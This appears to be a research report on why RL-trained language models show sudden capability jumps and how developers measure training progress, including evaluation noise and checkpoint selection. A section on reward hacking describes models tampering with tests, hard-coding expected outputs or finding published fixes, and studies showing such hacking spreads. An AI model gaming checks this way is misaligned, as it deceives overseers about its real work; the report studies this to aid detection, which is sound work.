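The strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to s^L × (1 − s). The first factor is tiny while the network still fails the task, and the second is tiny once the network makes almost no mistakes. The signal is therefore strongest in between, when the network sometimes succeeds but still makes mistakes.

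In practice, s is also lower on longer tasks, because a longer list has more wrong operations. Suppose the network gives the right operation 36 times as much weight as each wrong one. On a list of 5 operations, the right one gets 36/40, or 90%, of the total weight. On a list of 35, it gets 36/70, or 51%.

When training mixes tasks of several lengths, the network masters the short ones first, and practice on them keeps increasing the weight it gives to the right operation. Progress on longer tasks then depends on R, the ratio between one task length and the next. If R is moderate, the longer task starts to provide a useful signal while the network is still making mistakes on the shorter one, so the network keeps improving as it moves from one to the other. If R is large, the network has nearly perfected the shorter task while its answers on the longer one are still little better than guesses.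 Learning then depends on the few remaining mistakes on the shorter task, and the success rate on the longer task stays near zero for a long time.

The paper measures a plateau from the moment the network reaches 99% on one length to the moment it reaches 1% on the next. Apart from logarithmic factors, the length of the plateau for large ratios is proportional to

(L_max/η) × d^(C − 1)

Here L_max is the longest task length, η is the learning rate, d is the number of possible states, and C is a constant that describes how strongly the pretrained part of the network responds to the right operation. For moderate ratios, the exponent is at most C × (1 − C/(C + R)) − 1. With C = 4 and R = 2, for example, it falls from 3 to at most 1/3, which makes a big difference when d is large.

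For each length, the rise from 1% to 99% is quick whether the ratio is large or moderate. A gradual mix of difficulties only shortens the waits between these rises, so the average over all lengths looks more continuous.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

The proofs need conditions that no real training run meets exactly:

- The operations form a finite non-abelian simple group, a mathematical structure in which the order of operations matters. Exactly one operation leads from any given state to any other.
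- The number of states, d, grows towards infinity, and the longest task grows as a fixed power of d.
- Applying the listed operations in the wrong order, or repeating some, almost never leads to the right final state, so a reward is good evidence that the network followed the right steps.
- The network carries out single operations almost perfectly, and training doesn't change that part of it.
- At the start, the network gives every operation on the list equal weight.

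Training also samples all lengths equally often, starting from length C. The theorem about jumps requires R to grow with d, while the theorem about smoother progress requires R to stay at least 2 without growing.

Like the two-strategy model, the analysis uses the average update over all possible attempts, so real waits are likely to vary more than the formula predicts.

### Tests of the theory

The same paper reports experiments in which real language models were trained to multiply two N-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. When it trained only on 5-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from 4-, 5- or 6-digit numbers alone, and its skill extended to numbers of up to 9 digits. Whether a task provides a learning signal can therefore depend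 on the model.

The researchers then trained each model on a mix of lengths. The smaller model trained on either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9. The larger one trained on 4, 6 and 10 digits or on 4, 10 and 18. When the gaps between lengths were small, the models learned the lengths in order, with accuracy on each starting to rise quickly soon after the one before. When the gaps were large, the models plateaued for a long time before learning the next length, and their accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout.

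These results support the theory's account of plateaus better than its account of jumps, because performance on the longest tasks in the large-gap runs never rose sharply. In an artificial task with lengths of 5 and 35, performance on the longer length also stayed near zero to the end. The comparison for the larger language model is also flawed, because its large-gap mixture included 18-digit numbers, which are harder than anything in its small-gap mixture. The comparison for the smaller model is fairer, since both of its mixtures went up to 9 digits.

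In Sun and colleagues' REGEX and COMPR experiment, training on a task family of suitable difficulty didn't help when it exercised the wrong skill. The theory doesn't cover this case because its tasks differ only in length, so practice on a short task always helps with a longer one. The paper on implicit curricula acknowledges this limit and notes that hard problems may need rare skills that easy ones don't.

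### Signs of progress during a plateau

Success on slightly easier versions of a task is the most practical sign that a jump is coming. In the multiplication runs with small gaps in the training mixture, accuracy at one length rose shortly before accuracy at the next. This sign is available only when there are easier versions to test, and large gaps in the training mixture make the timing of the jump much less certain.

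Component skills may also improve first. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that models first got better at basic simplification steps and later combined several into single, larger steps. They also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough for it to find shortened solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. Someone who tracked only these shortened solutions would have missed the earlier improvement in basic steps.

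Developers could also count rare successes over many steps, which could reveal growth like the kind the HAS plateau may have hidden. They already have these counts because the checker scores every attempt. But a count is no use while it is still zero, which is the case where a warning would be most valuable.

A rising partial-credit score is a less reliable sign that the model will solve a task. The score rose on HAS, which the model eventually mastered, but also on PREPEND, which it never solved.

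Researchers can also look inside a model. In the theory, the weight on the right operation keeps growing during the plateau, while the success rate on the longer task stays flat. The accompanying experiments measured how often the network gave the right operation the most weight. When the network trained on a single length, this figure became high for short tasks and levelled off much lower for long ones. The figure indicated which tasks the network was learning, but because success on the long tasks never rose sharply, these runs did not test whether the figure rises before a jump. In a large model, researchers may not know in advance which internal quantity to measure.

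A simpler check is to measure pass@k before reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This check helps a developer judge whether a run is worthwhile, but it doesn't show when an improvement will come.

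### Collapses and the numbers behind them

Some abrupt changes come from numerical problems rather than new abilities. Microsoft AI traces the collapses in MAI-Thinking-1's STEM training to a mismatch in which the program that writes the attempts and the one that computes the updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this kind of mismatch with 32-bit numbers.

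Such differences compound in long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the two programs disagreed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole answer would differ by a factor of 2.7 at 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. Real errors partly cancel out, but the company found that they sometimes accumulated during training until a run collapsed.

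The two programs also use different versions of the model. The attempts come from a slightly older copy, up to 40 updates behind, and the training program corrects for this by comparing the old and new probabilities. Numerical errors distort the correction. Long attempts widen the gap between versions because they take longer to write, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. To compensate, Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate by 10% for its longest attempts.

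Its other remedies make the two programs agree more closely. Both use the same 16-bit number format. MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the training program reuses the experts (the parts that handle each token) chosen when the model wrote the attempt. When writing, the model picks only from the most likely tokens, which together account for 97% of the probability, and the training program reuses that list too. If it adjusted the excluded tokens as well, a run could collapse within a few steps.

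The company recovered from a collapse by fine-tuning an earlier model on the run's own solutions, a method it calls self-distillation. Solutions from several strong checkpoints worked better than solutions from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Solutions from very early checkpoints made the new model noticeably worse. A model can recover quickly this way because it is learning from worked examples, so a steep rise after a restart isn't evidence of a new discovery.

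Hard problems can cause another kind of instability. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, a term meant to encourage varied output destabilised some runs. It rewards high entropy, which means that the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that on the hard problems, this reward often made both entropy and answer length grow out of control. The most stable runs left out both this reward and the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

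Cheng and colleagues explain that training on hard problems raises entropy because it has to make unlikely solutions more likely. The conditions that allow a jump can therefore also make a run unstable. In Sun and colleagues' run on REGEX puzzles, the model jumped to a high success rate, but its performance collapsed when they kept training it.

### When the reward jumps but the ability doesn't

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting a flaw in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. In one DeepSeek run, for example, reward rose while programming accuracy fell. A hack can spread through training the way a genuine skill does, because training makes any attempt that earns reward more likely, whether or not it solves the problem. It may spread faster, because one trick can work on every problem whose check has the same flaw.

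The onset of reward hacking depends on whether the model ever tries to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a task in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its answer. The study measured cheating exactly by recording both whether the test passed and whether the mathematics was right. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Further training made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

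The no-signal calculation suggests why such a small amount can matter. If a model cheats in one attempt in 10,000, a group of 16 attempts includes a case of cheating about 0.16% of the time. If it cheats in one attempt in 100, the figure is about 15%. (The share of bad examples in the data need not equal the share of attempts in which the model cheats, so this is only an illustration.)

Other studies test whether earlier training can prevent hacking or limit the damage. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and versions of it that had gone through "character training", which teaches a model to follow given rules or values. The researchers trained all of them on programming tasks with exploitable checks, then measured hacking on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Character training did not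 prevent hacking on these new tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models that had learned to hack. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one kind of misconduct leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The researchers used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. They had first trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that a model with this belief would hack without becoming worse in other ways, but concluded that the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

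The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that hacking learned in one setting tends to carry over to others. The onset of hacking is therefore a more serious problem than a misleading reward curve, because the model's behaviour may also be changing in settings that nobody is testing. The reward measures only whether the model passes the tests it is given.

These experiments are good evidence that hacking spreads, but weaker evidence about how suddenly it starts in ordinary training. In some of them, cheating is the only way to earn a reward, whereas in a normal run honest solutions can earn one too. The runs in *Shallow Beliefs* were also very short, usually 24 steps, and comparing models before and after training can't show whether the change was gradual.

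The most direct way to tell a hack from a real jump is to record two scores, as Khalifa and colleagues did. If a model has learned the task, its scores should rise on both the training reward and a separate check that it can't exploit. On complicated tasks such a check may be impractical or impossible, so a sudden rise in reward needs a closer look at what the model did.

### Could a frontier model jump?

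In these experiments, jumps came when the model started with a very low success rate that was still high enough to learn from, received no reward for incomplete solutions, and faced many problems that needed the same missing skill. Theory also predicts that a shortage of problems of intermediate difficulty lengthens the plateau before the jump. Changing any of these conditions can remove the jump. For example, there is little or no plateau if the starting success rate is higher, and the plateau may never end if the rate is too close to zero.

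Large developers train under different conditions from those in Sun and colleagues' main experiment, which used 742 puzzles of a single kind. Microsoft AI's STEM collection, for example, contains more than 5 million problems of widely varying difficulty. If 1,000 of those problems depended on one missing skill, they would make up 0.02% of the collection, and a sudden improvement on them would leave the average almost unchanged. The model would also practise them so rarely that it might never acquire the skill. Sun and colleagues make this point too, and recommend tracking the hardest problems separately.

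Large models can still jump, because a narrow skill can appear suddenly within a broad collection of skills. The risk of a jump may be greater for long tasks in which a model uses tools, because success depends on many steps and the check often covers only the final result. Easier versions of such tasks may also be scarce.

There is still little evidence from larger models. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a large open model, to search for information over many steps. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts. *KARL* treats this as direct evidence of new capabilities. But 16 failures don't rule out a pass rate of a few per cent, so the model could probably have solved some of these problems before the round if given more attempts. The comparison also covers only the start and end of the round, so it doesn't show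 whether the improvement was sudden.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* only partly extends its findings to a real language model. In the artificial world, a single formula described thirteen training recipes, but it failed for lower learning rates and for models of other sizes. The researchers then examined four public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which behaved as expected on single decisions. The model couldn't yet play whole games reliably, so they couldn't train it on them or test whether it would make the same sudden transition.

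## How do developers track progress while a model is being trained?

A developer can notice a sudden transition only by measuring the model shortly before and shortly after it. Training teams monitor several signals, and how often they check each one depends largely on the time and computation it requires. The reward on training problems is available at every step with no extra work, while a full benchmark can take hours.

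### Reward on the training problems

The average reward quickly shows when something has broken, such as a checker that suddenly rejects everything.

The average pass rate on each training batch is a poor measure of ability, partly because each step uses different problems. A standard batch in the ScaleRL experiments contains 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. If pass rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 35 points, the random choice of 48 problems shifts the batch average by about 5 points (35/√48). Averaging over many steps removes most of this noise but also makes any sudden change look more gradual.

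Filtering distorts the average reward further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes a training program that discards groups of attempts with identical rewards and replaces them with other groups. As with Microsoft's filter, the average reward over the groups that are kept can stay flat while the model improves.

Reward can also rise without any gain in ability, through memorised answers or reward hacking. Microsoft AI used a language model to review attempts from its software-engineering training, and people then checked the suspicious ones. In some, the model being trained had searched the internet or the project's version history for the published fix, and in others it had tampered with the tests.

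### Pass rate on a held-out set

A held-out set removes some of these problems because the model never trains on it. Developers also test every checkpoint on the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out when they compare two checkpoints.

Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 held-out problems at random from the same collection as the training problems. The model attempts each problem 16 times, so one test takes 16,000 attempts. The 100 training steps between tests use 76,800 attempts at the standard batch size, so testing adds about 21% to the attempts the model has to generate.

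Developers can test a model more often when training runs are shorter. *AIPO* (2026), which trains models to reason through interaction, reports testing on held-out problems every 10 steps in its 200-step runs, or 20 times per run.

If the collection contains near-copies of the same problem, a random split may put one copy in the training set and another in the held-out set, and the held-out score will then partly reflect memorization.

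A single average also hides sudden gains on a few hard problems, so separate curves for easy and hard problems would help. Microsoft AI had four models, ranked by their AIME 2025 scores, attempt each of its training problems several times, then used the pass rates to sort the problems into difficulty brackets. The company describes this as a way to build training data, but a team could sort held-out problems the same way and plot a curve for each bracket.

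### Public benchmarks

Developers use public benchmarks such as AIME to check whether a skill carries over to problems outside the training set and to compare the model with others. These tests take a lot of computing because a reasoning model may generate tens of thousands of tokens per answer. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), one test of 16 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems took about eight hours. An ordinary training run in that study took 120 to 144 hours, so testing ten checkpoints this way would have made the run more than 50% longer. *Olmo 3* reports that testing took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team developed the training recipe for its 7-billion-parameter model.

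Testing takes time and computing power, which encourages developers to leave wide gaps between tests. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power, tested 13 intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think. Some early checkpoints were only 25 steps apart, but the last two, from steps 1,050 and 1,375, were 325 steps apart, a gap that could hide a sudden change.

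### Private tests

Companies also keep unpublished tests, whose questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. Microsoft AI tracks scores on its own olympiad-level and graduate-level science tests. It also requires every candidate for internal release to pass a fixed set of safety tests without doing worse than the previous accepted version. Experimental models that fall below a lower threshold trigger an early alert.

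Two features of those safety tests limit how well they measure progress. The company sets the pass mark relative to the best trade-offs its recent recipes have achieved, so the mark changes between release cycles, and two models that both pass may differ greatly. The company also gives more weight to prompts on which the model succeeds only some of the time, which makes small improvements easier to see. But a team that weighted its capability tests the same way would give the least weight to problems the model always fails, where a jump is most likely.

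### Entropy, length and divergence

Developers also track entropy, the randomness of the model's output, to check the condition of the run. A steady fall suggests that the model's attempts are becoming too alike to learn from, and a very rapid rise often precedes a collapse. Microsoft AI estimates entropy at every step and holds it near a target of 0.3 by adjusting the limit on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens.

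Once software adjusts a limit to hold entropy near a target, a flat entropy curve no longer shows that the run is healthy. The limit becomes more informative, because if it keeps moving in one direction, the run is pulling away from the target. Microsoft AI found that foreign words in the chain of thought appeared together with spikes in the numerical mismatch behind its training collapses. It then penalised non-English words, which should likewise make their number less useful as a warning.

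Developers can easily record average response length, but it is hard to interpret. Length and accuracy rose together during R1-Zero's training. Yet Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that a given model's longer answers were more likely to be wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens, even when the model had finished them. These findings can both hold if hard problems lead to longer answers. It can help to track something more specific, such as the share of answers that end in a loop, which *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026), a study of a related training method, plots beside AIME accuracy. If accuracy falls as looping rises, the cause is more likely a breakdown in the model's writing than a loss of mathematical skill.

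Teams can also measure how far a model has diverged from its base model by comparing the probabilities that the two give to the same text. Many older recipes penalise this divergence. *Olmo 3* omits the penalty and reports that training stayed stable. The measure doesn't show what the model has learned, because a new answer format can produce as much divergence as a new skill.

### How much of a score is chance?

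If every problem has a pass rate p, and the model makes k attempts at each of n problems, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/(n × k))

The error is largest when p is 0.5. At that value, one attempt at each of AIME's 30 problems gives an error of √(0.25/30), or about 9.1 points, and 16 attempts at each give an error of about 2.3 points. The ScaleRL test, with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, has an error of about 0.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

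The difference between two checkpoints' scores includes the error in both, so it is √2 times as noisy as a single score. This noise is about 13 points for single attempts at AIME, 3.2 points for 16 attempts and 0.6 points for the ScaleRL test.

Measured noise fits these figures well. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each (a seed fixes the sequence of random choices) and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is more than independent sampling could normally produce on AIME, and the largest standard deviation for the 2024 AIME in their main results table is 8.9 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, describes the 15 points as the largest difference between two seeds, which is more plausible.

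Later studies made more attempts per problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested two unchanged models with three seeds and 8 attempts per problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) did the same for three checkpoints with 32 attempts per problem. The table compares their results on the 2024 AIME with the formula.

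| Attempts per problem | Largest error by the formula | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | up to 8.9 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) |
| 8 | 3.2 points | 2.0 and 2.4 (*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*) |
| 32 | 1.6 points | 0.7 to 1.2 (*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*) |

The measured values are lower because many problems have pass rates far from 0.5. *Olmo 3*, which also makes 32 attempts per AIME problem, reports an average of 0.54 points over 14 models.

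Some published gains were within this noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The developers of the Open-RS series had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. The researchers recommend running small tests such as AIME with at least ten random seeds.

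### Errors that more attempts don't remove

Repeating a test reduces only the noise from sampling answers. The score also depends on which 30 problems the organisers happened to set, which matters if a team wants to know how good a model is at competition mathematics in general. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports large differences between years when models were tested on AIME papers from 1983 to 2025, with most models doing much worse on those from 1994 and 2025. If pass rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points, a score on 30 problems estimates general ability with an error of about 7 points, however many attempts the model makes. With 1,000 problems, the error is about 1.3 points.

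Scores also depend on the hardware and settings used for testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical tests on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points even when averaged over several seeds. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points. A developer who changes the test software or hardware halfway through a run can therefore cause a jump in the curve even if the model hasn't changed.

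Training itself is also random. Duan split the variation in how much a model improved on different problems during a single run into three parts. With 64 attempts per problem, sampling noise accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation. Another 28 to 36% was common to different runs from the same base model, and the rest, more than half, was specific to the run. Testing a model many times on each problem can therefore measure one run precisely without showing whether another run would improve on the same problems.

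### How noise imitates a jump, and how averaging hides one

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested an unchanged R1-Distill model with 16 random seeds, and the model's scores on the 2024 AIME ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. A developer who saw scores rise by that much during training could mistake random variation for progress.

Chance alone can make a model's score appear to jump. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.5 on every AIME problem throughout a run, and the team tests 20 checkpoints with one attempt per problem. By the binomial formula, the score will rise by at least 20 percentage points in about 8% of comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. Across 19 comparisons, the team can expect one or two such jumps even though the model isn't improving. With 16 attempts per problem, a rise that large would almost never occur by chance.

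Averaging scores from neighbouring checkpoints, as Microsoft AI did for its published STEM curves, makes false jumps less likely but blurs real ones. Tripling the number of attempts at each checkpoint would reduce noise as much as averaging three checkpoints, without the blurring, but would take three times as much evaluation compute. Developers who average could also publish the separate scores, which would require no extra evaluation.

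A team can save many checkpoints and test only some of them, which takes less computing than testing them all. If two consecutive tests give very different results, the team can go back and test the checkpoints in between.

### Choosing the best checkpoint afterwards

Developers often release or report the checkpoint with the highest score, but that score is partly luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, the best score among them will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high. This inflates the score by about 17 points on AIME with one attempt at each problem, 4 points with 16 attempts at each, and less than 1 point on the ScaleRL test.

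A progress curve can show a model's best recent score instead of its current one. *Where Groups Split* (2026) defines "best accuracy" as the highest score among the last five checkpoints. If chance typically moved each score by 2.3 points, this measure would overstate the accuracy of an unchanging model by about 2.7 points. It would also hide any collapse that lasted four checkpoints or fewer.

*Shuffled OPSD* (2026) avoids the bias by deciding in advance which checkpoint to report. It saves one every 10 steps but reports only the last, after 50 steps. The disadvantage is that a run may end when performance happens to be low. *AIPO* instead chooses the checkpoint with the best score on held-out problems and then reports its results on separate benchmarks. A lucky held-out score can still influence the choice, but it doesn't inflate the reported result. A team without separate benchmarks can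 get the same protection by testing the chosen checkpoint again with new attempts.

### Leaked, saturated and faulty tests

Contamination occurs when test problems, or close copies, are in the training data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that the text of some 2024 AIME problems is in pretraining data, and that some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. A rising score on such a test may reflect better recall.

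*Olmo 3* removed training examples that shared at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences. Microsoft AI searched for exact copies, then for texts with many of the same character sequences, and finally used a language model to find questions with similar meanings. The last search can catch a reworded problem that the others would miss.

Developers can also look for overfitting by comparing a model's scores on an older test and a newer one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, while its base model scored 20.7%. On the 2025 AIME, LIMR scored 7.8% and the base model 8.7%. They interpret such gaps as overfitting to the older test. But the base model also solved fewer of the 2025 problems, and rare successes can delay learning even when no test problems have leaked into the training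 data.

Duan found no sign of such leakage in the reinforcement learning data for another base model, R1-Distill-1.5B. A problem's similarity to the public training sets had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much the model improved on it. This result doesn't rule out leakage during pretraining.

A test becomes saturated when a model already solves nearly everything in it, and developers who track only that test can wrongly conclude that training has stopped working. The developers of Olmo 3 first trained their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to step 2,300. Over the additional steps, accuracy rose only from 96.1% to 96.2% on MATH, but from 72.5% to 78.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

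Faulty questions can also make a curve level off too early. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and a curve fitted to its scores will level off there because of the errors in the key. Faulty problems also make up a larger share of the problems that a model never solves. Suppose 5% of the problems in a set are too hard for the model and another 1% have wrong answers in the key. One in six of the problems it never solves is then faulty, and training will not produce a jump on those.

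Microsoft AI looked for wrong official answers in its training data by checking problems that its strongest solver rarely got right. A language model compared the solver's most common answer with the official one, with no labels to show which was which. If the model picked the solver's answer, the company dropped the problem.

Programming tasks are harder to check. Microsoft AI began with 4.87 million code changes from public projects and ended with 265,617 tasks that passed its checks. In repeated trials, each task's tests had to fail with no fix and pass with the known fix. Many of the other tasks failed for technical reasons. These checks can't show that the tests accept every correct solution, so a model may fail for solving the problem in an unexpected way. A model can also pass without solving the problem. Microsoft AI notes that SWE-bench once included the official solutions in the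 projects' version histories, where a model could find them, though the maintainers have since fixed this.

### A design that would detect a jump

The ScaleRL test is precise, but it runs only once every 100 steps and averages the results across all 1,000 problems. Developers could use the same number of attempts differently to make jumps easier to see.

| Part of the design | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups of problems | 10 (5 skills, each at an easier and a harder level) |
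| Problems per group | 50 |
| Attempts per problem | 8 |
| Steps between tests | 25 |
| Steps between saved checkpoints | 5 |
| Rise that triggers a closer look | 15 points in any group |

Each test uses 4,000 attempts and runs every 25 training steps, which averages 160 attempts per step, the same as in the ScaleRL schedule. The problems in a group should all need the same skill, and the base model should almost never solve the harder ones. Models often succeed on the easier problems first, so these may give an early warning of success on the harder ones. All the problems should be new, and people should check the answers to any that the model never solves.

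Each group has 400 attempts per test, so its score has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, and the difference between two tests has a standard error of at most 3.5. The alarm threshold, a rise of 15 points, is more than four times that. Over 1,000 steps, a team would make about 400 comparisons between neighbouring tests, and the chance of even one false alarm would be below 1%. A real rise of 20 points between two tests would trigger the alarm about nine times in ten. The alarm could miss a rise that starts before a test and ends after it, because each comparison would contain only part of the rise, so the team should also compare each test with the one two tests earlier.

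If a group has no successes in 400 attempts, its average pass rate is probably below 0.75%. Pooling ten such tests lowers that limit to about 0.075%, provided the rate hasn't changed much between tests. Pooling may therefore reveal a slow increase in rare successes before the jump.

After an alarm, the team would test the four saved checkpoints between the two readings and repeat both readings, with 32 new attempts per problem. This takes 9,600 attempts, about as many as 12 or 13 ordinary training steps, and reduces the error to at most 1.25 points. The results would show whether the rise took 5 steps or 25. The team should keep the length limit, prompt, temperature, software and hardware the same throughout. If it has to change one of them, it should test the same checkpoint under the old and new settings. A second check that the model never trains against would help rule out reward hacking.

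To find out whether the jump was specific to one run, the team could return to a checkpoint saved 50 steps before it and repeat the next 100 steps twice with different seeds. If all three runs jump at about the same step, the change was already under way at that checkpoint. If the timing varies widely, it depended on when the model happened to find its first few successes. The extra 200 steps would take little time in a small experiment, but more than two days in a run like Olmo 3's, where a step takes about 1,000 seconds.

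## Why can a new model seem to jump when training was smooth?

People outside a company compare one released model with the next, because they can't go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there. The newer model sometimes does things that no earlier model could do. This can happen even if the model improved gradually during training. The score may count only complete successes, the public may never have seen the versions in between, or something other than the amount of training may have changed.

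### Scores that count only complete success

The dispute about sudden abilities began with pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models up to a certain size scored no better than random guessing, while larger ones scored much higher.

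In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from the choice of score, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. For example, an exact-match score gives no credit for a long answer with one wrong digit. If researchers instead measure the probability that a model gives to each correct token, performance improves smoothly with scale.

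A 32-step task illustrates this. If all L steps of a task must succeed, each with reliability s, the earlier formula gives the probability of completing the task as s^L. The last column of the table gives the average number of steps completed if an attempt ends at its first failure.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
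| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

If a company released a model with a step reliability of 0.90 and then one with 0.98, a tester who tried each model ten times would probably see no complete successes from the older one and about five from the newer one. A tester who counted the steps completed in each attempt would see a rise from about 9 to 23, which is large but doesn't start from zero.

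Some researchers reply that the score explains only part of the suddenness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes work by Du and colleagues that linked sharp improvements to models crossing a particular pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that partial-credit scores smooth out some jumps but not all of them. For example, if researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many such models can rise gradually with scale even though hardly any single model has only part of the ability.

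Another reply is that the arithmetic is correct but doesn't make the jump an illusion. Often a result is useful only if the whole task succeeds. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, and a burglar who opens 31 of 32 locks gets nothing. If a model's chance of finishing a job rises from 3% to 52%, the model has become useful for that job, even if each of its skills improved only a little. The mirage argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of a jump than as a reason to ignore it. It also doesn't rule out real jumps within a training run, like the one on the factory puzzles.

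The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, and its later model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22. Although the average rose by 6 steps, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

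The simple formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that an attempt ends at its first failure. Under those assumptions, an average of 16 steps would imply a step reliability of about 0.953, and an average of 22 would imply about 0.976. The chance of complete success would then rise from 21% to 46%. Three successes in ten attempts is compatible with a 46% chance, and a model with a 21% chance would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. A gain of just over two percentage points in step reliability could therefore explain most of the apparent jump.

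But real steps are neither equal nor independent. The attack includes both scanning a network and reverse engineering, which hardly deserve equal weight, and a stolen password may make several later steps easier. A model can also retry a failed step while it has tokens left. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from the same test but scores progress by nine milestones, each covering several steps.

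One hard step can also hide a model's ability to do later ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second AISI simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI could conclude little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later model that gets past such an obstacle may suddenly complete many more steps, including some that the earlier model could have done if it had reached them.

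### Models that the public never sees

Smooth progress can also look like a series of jumps when the public sees only a few points on the training curve. If RL compute grows tenfold between two releases, as it roughly did from o1 to o3, a log-linear trend like the one Cheng and colleagues found on AIME would mean a 13-point jump in score. If four checkpoints in between were also released, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute, users would instead see five gains of about 2.6 points each.

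Broad measures show little sign of a jump between o1 and o3. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, and o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.1. That gain of 4.4 points in four months is close to the average rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best models since September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between the two, scored 144.6. The scores are too uncertain to rule out a small jump, but a tenfold increase in RL compute did not produce an obvious break in the trend.

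Outsiders occasionally get to test two versions of the same model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026). No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI points out that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release.

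The improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, could easily be luck. Two models that both had a 45% success rate would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, given ten attempts each. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Someone who saw only the newer checkpoint would have attributed the whole improvement over Opus 4.6 to a single release.

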